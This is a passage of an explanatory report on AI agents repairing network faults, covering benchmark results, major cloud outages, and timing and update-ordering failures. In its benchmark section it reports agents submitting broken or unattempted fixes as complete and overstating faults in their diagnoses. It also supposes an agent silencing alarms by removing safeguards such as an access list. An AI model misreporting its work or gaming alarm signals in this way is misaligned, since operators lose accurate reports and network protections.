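GPT-5.2 had the highest fix score, well above that of Claude 4.5 Opus, but its regression rate was about two and a half times as high as Claude's. The two models fully solved almost the same number of scenarios, about 59 and 56 of the 231, so nearly all of GPT-5.2's lead came from partial repairs. Partial repairs may be useful during an outage, but an operator who would accept only complete ones would have had little reason to choose GPT-5.2, and its failures would have done more damage.

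A low regression rate does not make a model useful either, since a model that changed nothing would have a rate of zero. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, had the lowest regression rate in the test, 2.0%, but its fix score was only 1.7%.

Models were better at diagnosis than at repair. GPT-5.2 scored about 77% both for locating the faulty routers and for explaining what was wrong with them, roughly 20 points above its score for fixing the faults. In some scenarios, models identified the faults but failed to correct them. They also did worse on larger networks and when there were more faults, often because they found one or two faults and stopped.

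Most models did better when they received every configuration file than when they received only the faulty ones, even though the full set contained far more irrelevant text. A likely reason is that some faults are mismatches between devices. For example, a wrong address at one end of a link is easier to recognise beside the correct address at the other end.

Cornetto gives the model an exact list of the broken requirements, which makes the task easier than real repair in that respect. It also tests each network only with its links working, so a fix that removed a backup route could still receive a full score. The researchers chose and injected the faults themselves, so the success rates do not predict how often a model would repair the mix of faults in a particular company's network.

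FaulT-Bench reports much better results. When there was a real fault, the agents' proposed repairs earned between 90% and 95% of the available marks on average. But the networks were small, with one injected fault each, and another language model graded the proposals without anyone applying them. Comparing a proposal with the expected answer can confirm that it would fix the fault, but may not show what else it would break.

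Another benchmark, *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), tested agents on three kinds of network task and reported average performance of only 13% to 38% on large, realistic requests.

### Adding tools and a verifier

The models in the first Cornetto study had one attempt and no way to check it. In June 2026 Asadli and colleagues reported what happened when they put models into the repair loop described above and ran them on the same 231 scenarios. They tested four models and studied GPT-5 mini in the most detail:

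| How GPT-5 mini worked | Fix score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no tools | 33.9% | 13.3% |
| Agent with tools, no verifier feedback | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| Agent with tools and verifier feedback | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Agent with verifier feedback and all files supplied at the start | 49.1% | 1.3% |

Even without the verifier, the agent with tools repaired more than the single answer did and caused about a third as many regressions, but it cost 9 cents per scenario instead of 2. The tools let it choose which files to read, correct one fault at a time and look at its edits before submitting them.

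Verifier feedback then reduced regressions from 4.4% to 1.3%, but the fix score also fell, from 45.2% to 40.8%. Asadli and colleagues suggest that the extra checks make the model more cautious. Suppose an edit restores 60 requirements and breaks 20. An agent without feedback submits the edit and gets credit for the 60, but an agent that receives the 20 new failures as feedback may withdraw it. The agent's undo command also cancels every edit made since the last successful check, so undoing a bad edit can remove good ones too.

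Running the verifier also leaves an agent with fewer of its 30 steps for reading files. The last row of the table suggests that this matters. When the agent had all the files from the start, its fix score rose to 49.1% and its regression rate stayed at 1.3%. At least for this model, then, repair could improve without making the changes less safe.

The lower fix score may also be partly due to chance. With verifier feedback, the agent scored 42.7% when it had only 20 steps, slightly more than it did with 30, and Asadli and colleagues think that random variation may explain the difference. Feedback slightly raised the fix score of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that anyone can download, from 18.6% to 20.0%, and its regression rate fell from 5.6% to 2.9%. With feedback, the regression rate therefore fell for both models, but the fix score fell for only one.

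Many operators would accept GPT-5 mini's trade-off. On these averages, the agent restored about 31 requirements for each one it broke when it had feedback, compared with about 10 when it didn't. Engineers can take over if the agent fails to repair a fault they already know about, but a regression is a new fault that nobody is looking for.

The 1.3% is probably better than an operator could expect in practice, because the verifier tested each edit against the same complete set of requirements the researchers later used for scoring. Few companies have written down everything their network must do, and a verifier checks only the requirements it is given.

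### Results from newer models

Most of the models tested in Cornetto and its follow-up date from late 2025 or early 2026. Newer models have since overtaken them, so the scores don't show the limit of what current models can do. More recent tests of related tasks have had mixed results.

In NetConfArena, published in August 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 85% of the configuration tasks. It met 96% of the individual goals on average, but a task counted as passed only if all its goals were met. The networks were small, and the agents were building something new instead of searching for an unknown fault.

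In a test from September 2026, newer models still struggled to trace connections between files. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Detect and Repair Artifact Drift in Network Experiments?*, asked agents to correct the written records of network experiments, including logs, results and conclusions. Models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 passed about 80% of the time. The two better-performing groups of agents succeeded in more than 90% of attempts when the error was a single obvious contradiction, but in fewer than 30% when they had to infer an unstated relationship between several files. The agents were repairing records rather than networks, but many network faults also lie in the relationship between files.

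Zhang and colleagues ran each agent five times on each problem. In 27.7% of agent-problem pairs, the agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so an operator who sees an agent repair a fault once cannot assume it will repair the same fault again.

Results were much worse in *SRE-Marathon* (2026), which tests agents on cloud services that keep changing while the agents work. Only one agent handled any fault from beginning to end, and it handled 2 out of 59 when using the GPT-5.6 Luna model. These were faults in software services, not routers, and agents did better in shorter runs with fewer faults. The newest models would probably improve on the original Cornetto scores, but none of these tests can show by how much.

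The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds fairly strong evidence for agents that gather information and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change configurations.

### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

An agent may submit a fix as finished when it does not work. NetConfArena measures how often this happens by running hidden tests on the submitted configurations. Across the eight versions of the agent, between 3% and 46% of all runs ended with a submitted configuration that failed the tests. In the worst case, a small model called Qwen3-8B, more than four-fifths of the submissions were wrong.

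DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, submitted the task without attempting any configuration in 7.9% of runs when it used its extended reasoning mode. In these runs, it had typically tried to send several commands at once, received an error message and submitted instead of trying again. A system that treated every submission as a completed repair would have closed those cases with the network unchanged.

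An agent may also judge a fix by whether the alarm has stopped. But an alarm usually tracks one measurement, which can return to normal while the fault remains. If a link keeps failing and recovering, an agent can end the alarms by shutting the link down, which leaves the network without a spare path. Restarting an overloaded device empties its queues until the load builds up again. In the branch office, an agent could remove the whole access list from R2's link instead of correcting line 10. Traffic would return and the complaints would stop, but R2 would forward all the traffic that the list had been blocking.

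An AI system that repairs a network well may still explain the fault poorly. In the Cornetto follow-up, agents with tools generally repaired more than models answering once, but their written diagnoses were often less accurate because they named more faults that did not exist. An engineer who later relied on those diagnoses could waste time on devices that had never been faulty.

Zhang and colleagues found a related problem in the experiment records. One record included the claim that a network blocked certain traffic from end to end. The agent tried to correct this by writing that the network did not block it. The evidence covered only how individual filters treated the traffic, so it supported neither claim. If an agent made the same unsupported claim after a repair, the next engineer might take it as proof that the connection worked.

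Stronger evidence comes from tests the agent did not choose and measurements it cannot alter. For the branch office, this could mean opening a connection from the head office to a branch computer, checking that forbidden traffic is still blocked, and watching for the fault to return over the next few hours. If the agent writes its own tests, a mistake in its diagnosis is likely to carry over into them, since an agent that wrongly blames a link will test that link. Outsiders can also plant misleading telemetry. Operators can defend against this by confirming important readings with an independent source and enforcing safeguards outside the agent's control.

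## How one wrong change reaches a whole network

The wrong "deny" in R2's list cut off one branch office. Mistakes just as small have taken thousands of websites offline and disrupted a cloud provider's services worldwide. Much of the difference in scale comes from the systems that carry out and distribute a change. A command may select far more than its author intended, and an automatic task may repeat the mistake until someone stops it. Some systems copy a setting to every server within seconds, before monitoring can detect a problem. The software that receives the setting may then crash because its programmers never expected that value.

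Three outages at Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up other organisations' websites, and one at Google Cloud show how this happens.

### A request that matched every customer

Some Cloudflare customers bring their own internet addresses. Cloudflare announces their prefixes to other networks over BGP, so that traffic for those addresses reaches Cloudflare first. On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 prefixes it was announcing for customers by mistake. Other networks then had no route to those addresses, and users' connections failed.

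The mistake came from a new clean-up task. Until then, Cloudflare's staff had removed prefixes by hand when customers asked. The company considered manual work of this kind risky because it was so close to the live network. The new task would regularly look up the prefixes awaiting deletion and delete them. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, published the relevant code from the task and from the server that answered it. In simplified form, it worked like this:

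```
task sends:  GET /v1/prefixes?pending_delete

server:      value = the text after "pending_delete="
             if value is not empty:  return prefixes awaiting deletion
             otherwise:              return all customer prefixes
```

The task sent the server a request with the filter "pending_delete" but no value for it, so the server skipped the filter and returned every customer prefix. The task treated them all as awaiting deletion and started deleting them. Any value, even "false", would have produced the right list and prevented the outage, because the server checked only whether the value was empty.

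Answering a blank filter with the full list is reasonable when someone only wants to read the list, but dangerous when a program deletes whatever it receives. A reviewer who saw only the task's request could easily have missed the problem, because the request looks like a sensible way to ask for prefixes awaiting deletion.

Cloudflare's tests also missed the error. Engineers had successfully tested the steps a customer would follow to manage prefixes, but not what would happen when the task changed customer data on its own. The test environment's artificial data was also too unlike the real data to expose the error. The faulty code was in Cloudflare's code base for two weeks before it reached the live system.

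The task was ordinary automation that followed fixed instructions, and Cloudflare introduced it as part of a programme to make changes to its network safer. Tuber and Trumic do not report that an AI agent made the change.

### Repeating the mistake until someone stops it

The task did not delete all the prefixes at once. It worked through the list, and each deletion took effect immediately because Cloudflare's address database directly controlled the live network. This is how the outage unfolded:

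| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:46 | Cloudflare finishes deploying the software that contains the task |
| 17:56 | The task starts and the first prefixes disappear |
| 18:13 | Engineers begin investigating errors on one of Cloudflare's own websites |
| 18:21 | Cloudflare calls in the team responsible for the address database |
| 18:46 | An engineer stops the task and disables future runs |
| 19:19 | Customers begin restoring their own prefixes |
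| 20:30 | Cloudflare completes the release that restores prefixes whose other settings survived |
| 21:08 | Cloudflare begins sending missing settings to all its servers |
| 23:03 | Cloudflare restores the last prefixes |

The task withdrew about 22 prefixes a minute, a rate that would have removed all 4,306 in a little over three hours. This was slow enough for engineers to save most of them, although nobody had designed the pace as a safeguard. The task had no rule to stop it after an unusual number of deletions. Because each deletion succeeded, nothing in the task's results would have shown that it was doing harm.

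The repetition isn't reported to have involved an AI agent either. The task ran for 50 minutes because Cloudflare had set it up to run automatically and it took that long for an engineer to identify and stop it.

Stopping the task did not restore service, and repairs took over four more hours. The deletions had affected customers differently. Most had lost only the BGP announcements, which they could switch back on from Cloudflare's control panel. Some had also lost service bindings, the records that assign Cloudflare's products to a range of addresses, and could restore only some of their prefixes. Others had lost all their bindings and could not switch their announcements back on, because no product was assigned to receive the traffic.

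Cloudflare restored about 800 prefixes by around 20:20. For the other 300 or so, engineers had to recover deleted records and send the settings to every machine at the edge of Cloudflare's network. Recovery was harder because the same database held both the settings customers had chosen and the state of the live network. After the task altered it, engineers had no separate, current record of what the network should look like and had to work from earlier copies.

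Tuber and Trumic put the total duration at 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline shows 5 hours and 7 minutes between the first withdrawal and the last repair.

### Copying a setting everywhere at once

Cloudflare had begun its safety programme after two larger outages in late 2025. In both, an error reached servers across its network before anyone could stop it.

The first, on 18 November 2025, involved Cloudflare's bot detector, a machine-learning model that scores each web request by how likely it is to have come from a program rather than a person. The model uses about 60 features, or traits of the request, which are listed in a file. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network, because attackers change their methods quickly.

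At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions in the database that supplied the feature file. They wanted finer control over who could run which queries, partly so that one user's bad query could not affect others. The database stores its data in underlying tables on several machines and gives users a combined view. Before the change, a query for a table's columns returned only those in the combined view, but the new permissions also exposed those in the underlying tables. The query that built the feature file gave the table's name without specifying the combined view or the underlying tables, so it now returned duplicates and the file grew.

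Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles customers' web traffic, reserved memory for no more than 200 features (Cloudflare, 2025). The new file exceeded that limit and crashed the newer version of the proxy, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots could have turned away real visitors. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size but does not explain how doubling about 60 features would exceed 200.

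Cloudflare was introducing the new permissions gradually, one part of the database at a time. This did little to limit the damage, because every file went to the whole network, regardless of which part produced it. If the query ran on an updated part, the file was bad. Five minutes later, the query might run on a part that hadn't been updated and produce a good file. The network therefore failed and recovered repeatedly until every part of the database had the new permissions.

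This pattern led the engineers to suspect an attack, because internal errors do not usually fix themselves every few minutes. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, went down at the same time. The engineers investigated for about two hours before they were confident that the feature file was the cause. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing and distributing new files, which could have overwritten any correction, and by 14:30 they had sent out an older, working version. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

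Machine learning had only a small part in the outage. The bot detector used the feature file but did not create or distribute it. People changed the permissions, a fixed query selected the features, and ordinary automation copied the file to the servers. The crash came from conventional code that failed to handle an overly long list. Cloudflare does not report that an AI agent made any of these changes. It later called the outage a failed rollout of its machine-learning classifier, but in its original account it described a bad list of inputs and did not mention a new model.

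The second outage happened on 5 December 2025, while Cloudflare was protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Engineers were gradually raising the limit on how much of each web request Cloudflare's firewall could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Customers' traffic did not depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off.

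They did this with a kill switch, a control that quickly disables a misbehaving rule. Kill switches used a separate distribution system, which sent changes to every server within seconds. Engineers had used them before and followed the standard procedure, but they had never applied one to a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. The older version of the proxy correctly skipped the rule, but a bug that had gone unnoticed for years then made it try to read the results the rule would have produced. It found none and returned an error.

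Cloudflare (2025) says its December outage affected customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic. The change went out at 08:47 and had taken full effect by 08:48. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50. By then the change had reached every server, so the alerts could help shorten the outage but not contain it. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service returned a minute later because the correction spread just as quickly. Cloudflare does not report that an AI agent made the change or operated the kill switch.

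Engineers sent the change that seemed risky through the gradual system and the one that seemed harmless through the instant system. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes the change sent instantly as "a seemingly innocent – but global – configuration change". A team that uses the gradual system only for changes it considers dangerous has to recognise the danger in advance, and here the danger came from a combination nobody had tried.

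The outages also affected customers differently depending on which version of the proxy handled their traffic. In November the newer version crashed, while the older one kept traffic moving but produced useless bot scores. In December the older version failed, while the newer one, written in a different programming language, did not contain the bug. Cloudflare was running both versions only because it was moving customers to the newer one. It has since built a system that sends out most configuration changes gradually.

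### Crashing on an unexpected value

Cloudflare traced both outages to code that assumed its inputs would always be valid. The same kind of assumption had disrupted Google Cloud worldwide five months before the first Cloudflare outage.

Programs use Google Cloud by sending it requests, for example to read a file or start a server. A Google program called Service Control checks whether each request is authorised and whether the customer is within a quota, a limit on use. Each region runs Service Control separately with its own database, but Google copies the quota rules between regions almost instantly so that the limits are the same everywhere.

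*Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (Pingoru, 2025) reproduces Google's full incident report. On 29 May 2025, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. It released the code one region at a time and saw no problem, because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of quota rule was present, and none existed yet.

On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a rule with some fields mistakenly left blank entered Google's systems, which copied it to every region within seconds. The new code in Service Control tried to use the missing information and crashed. Each time Service Control restarted, it read the same rule and crashed again. Many Google cloud products, Gmail, Google Calendar and other services began rejecting requests. Servers that customers were already running were unaffected.

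Engineers began work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. Google had included a "red button" for turning off the new check in an emergency. It was ready about 25 minutes into the incident, and Google finished applying it everywhere within 40.

Most regions then recovered, but the large region in the central United States did not. When many copies of Service Control restarted there at once, they overloaded the database they all read from. Programs can spread out such demand by waiting a random time before trying again and lengthening the wait after each failure, but Service Control did not. Engineers had to limit how fast it restarted and direct some of its requests to other databases. Service Control took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully in that region. Google's public status system was also down, so Google's first report to customers appeared about an hour after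 the crashes began.

Google does not report that an AI agent created the rule. In its first summary, Google gave the cause as "an invalid automated quota update", which suggests ordinary automation, but the full report does not identify who or what left the fields blank.

Google had introduced the code gradually, as a careful operator should. But no region ran the faulty part during the rollout, so the fact that each one stayed healthy did not show that the next would be safe. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, compares the hidden bug to a land mine that nobody stepped on during the rollout. The data that later triggered the bug was not introduced gradually and went everywhere at once.

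Google says its engineers would have caught the error in testing if they had put the new check behind a feature flag, a setting that turns new code on for a few projects at a time. Hochstein questions this because the fault stayed hidden for two weeks on the live system. A flag would have exposed the fault only if someone had also tested the check with a rule that triggered it.

The Windows defect behind Microsoft's November 2026 email outage was similarly hidden because it existed only in the configuration the email service used.

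Google also promised to let requests through when one of Service Control's checks fails. If a quota check stops working, some customers exceed their limits for a while. The same approach would be dangerous in a firewall, because a fault could let through traffic that the company meant to block. Operators therefore have to decide for each check whether wrongly blocking traffic is worse than wrongly allowing it.

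Many of the changes behind these outages were meant to make a system safer or more reliable. Cloudflare was replacing risky manual work, tightening database permissions and protecting customers from a security flaw. Hochstein has long suspected that once a system is fairly reliable, most of its major incidents involve either a person trying to fix a minor problem or a part meant to improve reliability behaving unexpectedly. Hochstein could not tell whether Google's outage fitted this pattern. A few well-known cases are not enough to confirm the pattern, because companies make many such improvements without trouble. If the pattern holds, it matters for AI agents that repair networks, because they are meant to improve reliability.

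### What an AI agent could add

An AI agent usually changes a network through existing databases and distribution systems, so it could set off any of these failures. It might also cause them more often or make them harder to stop. The reasons to expect this are mostly inferences, because none of the outages described so far has been traced to a network change made by an AI agent. Companies do not always disclose what produced a change, so the lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring.

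The best evidence concerns the number of changes, and comes from the rush to repair software flaws found by AI models. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked faulty security patches to the outages at the National Security Agency and several banks in November 2026. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in repairing flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. Cliff Steinhauer of the non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams do not always have time to test every update fully.

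In these accounts, AI gives people more changes to make, but no AI agent applies them. The congressional official quoted in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI That Caused* (Tangermann, 2026) describes organisations pushing through too many patches at once, although the headline doesn't make this clear. The patches were also changes to software, not to routers or firewalls.

Making fewer changes would not necessarily be safer, because attackers can exploit a known flaw until someone repairs it. Steinhauer compares patching to closing a bridge to mend a crack, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the bridge collapse. Steinhauer expects the number of patches to fall once organisations deal with the underlying problems in their software.

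It is reasonable to infer that AI agents would increase the number of network changes in the same way, because operators want them to handle faults that their staff have no time for. If the proportion of bad changes stayed the same, more changes would mean more failures. But an agent that made mistakes less often than people do could make more changes and still cause fewer outages.

The danger from greater speed is also inferred. An agent could hardly spread a setting much faster than Cloudflare and Google already did, but it could make the next change much sooner than a person would. During Cloudflare's November outage, an agent might have tried a new remedy every few minutes, leaving engineers with many more changes to investigate. Because the network kept recovering by itself, the agent might also have concluded that its latest remedy had worked. Mullin suggested that AI was behind the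 November 2026 outages, based on a related worry that one change by AI that repairs its own code could set off others. He credited the idea to a technology expert (Edwards, 2026, *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*).

An agent that can run any command may also produce combinations that neither its makers nor the makers of the equipment have tested. In experiments, agents have already replaced link addresses they were given and sent commands to healthy routers. Such commands could expose hidden bugs in live networks, though this is an inference. Cloudflare's December outage shows how it could happen. Engineers caused a failure by applying a familiar procedure to a new type of rule.

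Finally, agents that use the same model might make the same mistake in many places. If the model mistakes an unusual access rule for an error, agents at every company that uses the model could remove similar rules, even if the companies' networks are unconnected. A supplier could also introduce a new weakness into all its customers' agents with one model update, unless customers can delay the update.

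No one has reported such a failure across several networks, and the experiments only partly support the idea. In the repeated tests on experiment records by Zhang and colleagues, 72.3% of agent-problem pairs either succeeded in all five attempts or failed in all five. This suggests that some failures are systematic, although an agent that fails every time can fail in a different way each time. Differences between networks would add more variation.

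An AI agent might also prevent some of these failures. Cloudflare's clean-up task had no way to detect that thousands of prefixes was far too many for a routine deletion. An agent might have flagged this to an engineer before continuing, although a simple limit on deletions would have caught the error more dependably. Cloudflare now uses AI to check its engineers' code against written rules, and it believes those rules would have stopped the code behind its November and December outages from reaching the live network.

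## Failures of timing: old data, competing automation and the order of updates

Changes that are each correct on their own can still fail together. An automated system may respond to a problem that has since changed, or overwrite a newer setting from another system. A sound new configuration may cause traffic loss while only some devices have it. These failures depend on when each change takes effect, so a reviewer who examines one change at a time can easily miss them.

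### Acting on old measurements

Suppose two links, A and B, share 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s) of traffic, and an automated system tries to keep 50 on each. At every step it measures how far link A is above or below 50 and moves traffic to compensate. If x is that error, it changes like this:

```
x(t+1) = x(t) − K · x(t−d)
```

K is the strength of the correction. With K = 1, the system moves exactly the excess it measured, and with K = 1.5, it moves 50% more. The delay d is the age of the measurement, in steps.

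Both links carry 50 Gb/s until link A suddenly rises to 60, an error of 10. With K = 1.5, this follows:

| Step | Error, current data (d = 0) | Traffic on A | Error, data one step old (d = 1) | Traffic on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| 1 | −5 | 45 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 52.5 | −5 | 45 |
| 3 | −1.25 | 48.75 | −20 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 50.63 | −12.5 | 37.5 |
| 5 | −0.31 | 49.69 | 17.5 | 67.5 |
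| 6 | 0.16 | 50.16 | 36.25 | 86.25 |

With current data, the system overshoots each time, but each error is half the size of the last. With data one step old, the swings grow. At step 2, link A is already below its target, but the system moves another 15 Gb/s away because its latest measurement still shows 60 Gb/s. If each link can carry 80 Gb/s, link A is overloaded by step 6, even though the two links together can carry 160 Gb/s.

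A more careful correction can also fail. With K = 1 and data one step old, traffic on link A cycles through 60, 60, 50, 40, 40, 50 forever, even though every correction exactly matches the measured error.

Suppose the error is multiplied by a constant factor z at each step. With d = 1, the rule then gives z² = z − K. For any K above 1/4, the solutions are complex numbers of size √K, so the error swings from side to side and the size of the swings is multiplied by √K at each step. The swings shrink only if K is below 1. At K = 1.5 they grow by about 22% a step. For a delay of d steps, the error dies out only if K is above 0 and below 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)). The upper limit is 2 with current data, 1 with data one step old, about 0.62 with data two steps old and about 0.15 with data ten steps old.

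Two systems that are safe on their own can also exceed the limit together. With K = 0.75 and data one step old, either system would balance the links by itself, but if both respond to the same measurement, their corrections add up to K = 1.5, the case in the table. Testing each system alone would not reveal the problem.

Real traffic also changes independently of the system's corrections, and delays vary, so an operator cannot apply these exact limits to a live network. But the older the data, the gentler the corrections generally have to be. A system can also wait until its last correction shows up in the measurements before it makes another, which is safer but slower.

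Part of the delay comes from the equipment. In *A Network-State Management Service* (2014), Sun, Mahajan and colleagues timed a Microsoft program from when it read that a link was dropping packets until the link was off. The program's decision took 0.13% of that time, while applying the shutdown commands to the switch took 57.7%. Most of the rest was idle time between scheduled runs. An AI agent that spends minutes reading configurations would take much longer to decide, and its first readings would be minutes old by then. Bilal and colleagues list outdated evidence among the new kinds of failure that language-model tools bring to network operations.

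### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, an outdated check and two competing copies of a program set off a disruption of more than 14 hours in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon's cloud, AWS. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to the software that manages DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many customers and other AWS services depend on. DNS, the Domain Name System, translates names into the network addresses that programs connect to.

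AWS constantly updates DynamoDB's DNS records to add capacity and avoid failed hardware. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists which equipment should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, run independently in separate locations so that the service can survive the loss of one. Each copy picks up the latest plan and applies it to DynamoDB's DNS names one by one.

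An Enactor checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. That night, one Enactor ran into unusually long delays. With invented plan numbers, the sequence was:

1. Enactor 1 confirms that plan 100 is newer than the plan in use and slowly starts to apply it.
2. The Planner writes plans 101 to 130.
3. Enactor 2 quickly applies plan 130 to every name and starts a clean-up that deletes much older plans.
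4. Enactor 1 reaches DynamoDB's main name for the region and replaces plan 130 with plan 100.
5. Enactor 2's clean-up deletes plan 100, which removes every address from that name's record.

Both checks were correct when they were made. Plan 100 was newer than the plan in use when Enactor 1 checked, and it was old enough to delete by the time the clean-up ran. The fault was a race condition, which appears only when independent operations happen in an unlucky order. AWS had made each update a transaction so that two Enactors could not mix their plans in one record, but a transaction could still replace a new plan with an old one. Repeating the age check as part of each update would have stopped Enactor 1 from overwriting the newer plan, and the clean-up would have done no harm if it had skipped any plan in use.

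The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped the Enactors from applying another plan, so people had to repair it by hand. They identified the DNS problem after 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time. AWS then switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. Both systems were ordinary automation, with no AI agent involved.

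DynamoDB's return set off more timing failures. AWS's server management software holds a temporary lease on each physical server, and many leases had expired during the outage. The software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that its attempts timed out before they finished, and the retries added to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. The software recovered at 5:28 a.m., but by then another system had a backlog of network settings to send to new servers.

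Out-of-date information then caused errors in the health checks that decide which equipment may receive traffic. AWS brought new servers into service before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the equipment was healthy. The results alternated between failure and success, and the automation repeatedly removed equipment and put it back. This overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. Engineers ended the connection errors by turning off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. An AI agent that relied on the same checks could have made the same mistake, because a failed check did not show that the network settings had yet to arrive.

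### Systems that undo each other's work

The Enactors had the same goal, but automated systems can also have conflicting goals. In the branch office, an AI agent might repair line 10 of R2's list by changing "deny" to "permit", while a compliance tool compares R2 with an approved configuration that still has "deny" and changes it back. The branch would repeatedly gain and lose its connection until someone corrected the approved configuration.

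Mobile operators face this problem in O-RAN, a set of specifications that lets them combine radio equipment and software from different suppliers. Several control applications can manage the same radio cells. Two of them may send different values for the same setting, which a controller can easily detect. They may also change different settings that affect the same behaviour, such as an antenna's angle and the point at which phones switch to the next cell. Conflicts that arise only through the network's response are the hardest to find. For example, one application may switch off quiet cells to save energy while another moves users to those cells because they are quiet.

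People still do much of the work of reconciling such aims. In their survey of network automation, Zhang and colleagues note that many closed loops cover only one part of a network and offer little support for decisions that span several.

Microsoft built Statesman to coordinate the programs that managed its cloud data centres. Sun and colleagues describe the kind of accident it was meant to prevent. One program tries to shut down a switch that is corrupting packets while another tries to upgrade the switch beside it. Either action alone is safe because the other switch can carry the traffic, but both at once would disconnect a whole group of server racks.

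Programs that use Statesman read the network's current state and submit proposals to change it, but they cannot change it directly. Statesman checks each proposal against those it has already accepted and against the latest state of the network, which may have changed since the program wrote the proposal. It then calculates whether the combined result would break a safety rule. Microsoft used two rules: every rack must have a physical path to the other racks and to the outside, and 99% of pairs of racks must keep at least half of their normal capacity. Statesman applies the proposals that pass and sends the reason for each rejection to the program that submitted the proposal.

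In one recorded case, a program was upgrading switches in groups of four, and the capacity rule allowed it to take two out of service at once. Before it reached the fourth group, another program shut down a faulty link there. Statesman let the upgrade program take down the switch on the disabled link together with one other, because taking down that switch did not reduce the affected rack's capacity any further. It then limited the program to one switch at a time for the last two, and neither program needed any information about the other.

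If two programs propose different values for the same setting, Statesman can accept the newer proposal or let programs lock equipment. On the links between data centres, an upgrade program takes a high-priority lock on a router. The program that manages traffic then can't get its own lock, so it moves its traffic elsewhere. The upgrade begins once the router carries no traffic.

Statesman ran in ten data centres, where a round of checks typically took a few seconds. Its two rules covered only physical connections and capacity, so it would have accepted the wrong "deny" on R2, which cuts off the branch without disabling any link or switch. It could also accept part of a proposal and reject the rest. Sun and colleagues had seen no harm from this, but they planned to let programs mark settings that Statesman must accept or reject as a group. An AI agent's repair may consist of several edits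 that work only together, so applying only some of them could leave a new fault.

Statesman also could not stop people or programs from changing equipment directly, although it might later undo their changes. When operators reset one switch to its factory software, Statesman detected the difference and upgraded the switch again. This was useful, but the same behaviour could reverse a deliberate emergency change or a repair by an AI agent that had bypassed Statesman.

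Several AI agents on one network would probably be harder to coordinate than these programs. An agent may respond differently each time the same fault occurs, so it is impractical to list every possible conflict in advance. A system like Statesman does not need such a list, because it checks the combined effect of the changes the agents propose.

### When only some devices have the change

A single change can also conflict with itself while it spreads. Suppose the head office at R1 and the branch at R3 each have an internet connection, and all three routers send internet traffic out through R1. The company wants to use R3's connection instead, so an engineer has to edit a fixed route on each router. The new configuration is correct, but most of the intermediate states are not:

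| Routers already changed | R1 sends to | R2 sends to | R3 sends to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Internet | R1 | R2 | Works |
| R1 | R2 | R1 | R2 | Loop between R1 and R2 |
| R2 | Internet | R3 | R2 | Loop between R2 and R3 |
| R3 | Internet | R1 | Internet | Works |
| R1 and R2 | R2 | R3 | R2 | Loop between R2 and R3 |
| R1 and R3 | R2 | R1 | Internet | Loop between R1 and R2 |
| R2 and R3 | Internet | R3 | Internet | Works |
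| All three | R2 | R3 | Internet | Works |

In a loop, two routers pass a packet back and forth until a counter in the packet reaches zero and one of them drops it. Of the six possible orders for the edits, only R3, R2, R1 avoids a loop, so the engineer has to start at the new exit and work backwards.

Making changes in the wrong order can also open a security gap. *Abstractions for Network Update* (Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues, 2012) describes a network that sends guests through one filter, which blocks remote logins, and students through another, which allows everything. To spread the load, the operator wants to send guests through the students' filter and move the students to a third one. Tightening the students' filter first would block the students' remote logins, while redirecting the guests first would let them log in to machines they should not reach. The safe plan is to move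 the students, wait for their last packets to clear the old filter, tighten it and then redirect the guests. Some changes, such as swapping the roles of two filters, have no safe order.

Updating every device at the same instant would not fully solve the problem, because packets already on their way would meet the old rules on one device and the new rules on the next. Reitblatt and colleagues instead propose a two-phase update, in which devices stamp each packet with the version of the configuration it must follow:

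1. The operator adds the new rules to devices inside the network and keeps the old ones. Each set applies only to packets with its own version number.
2. Devices at the edge of the network start stamping incoming packets with the new number.

The operator can delete the old rules once the last packets with the old number have left the network. In the three-router example, a packet that enters at R1 with the old number leaves from R1, and one with the new number travels through R2 to R3, so neither can loop. Reitblatt and colleagues proved that if a requirement about each packet's path, such as never looping or always passing through a firewall, holds under both configurations, it also holds throughout the update.

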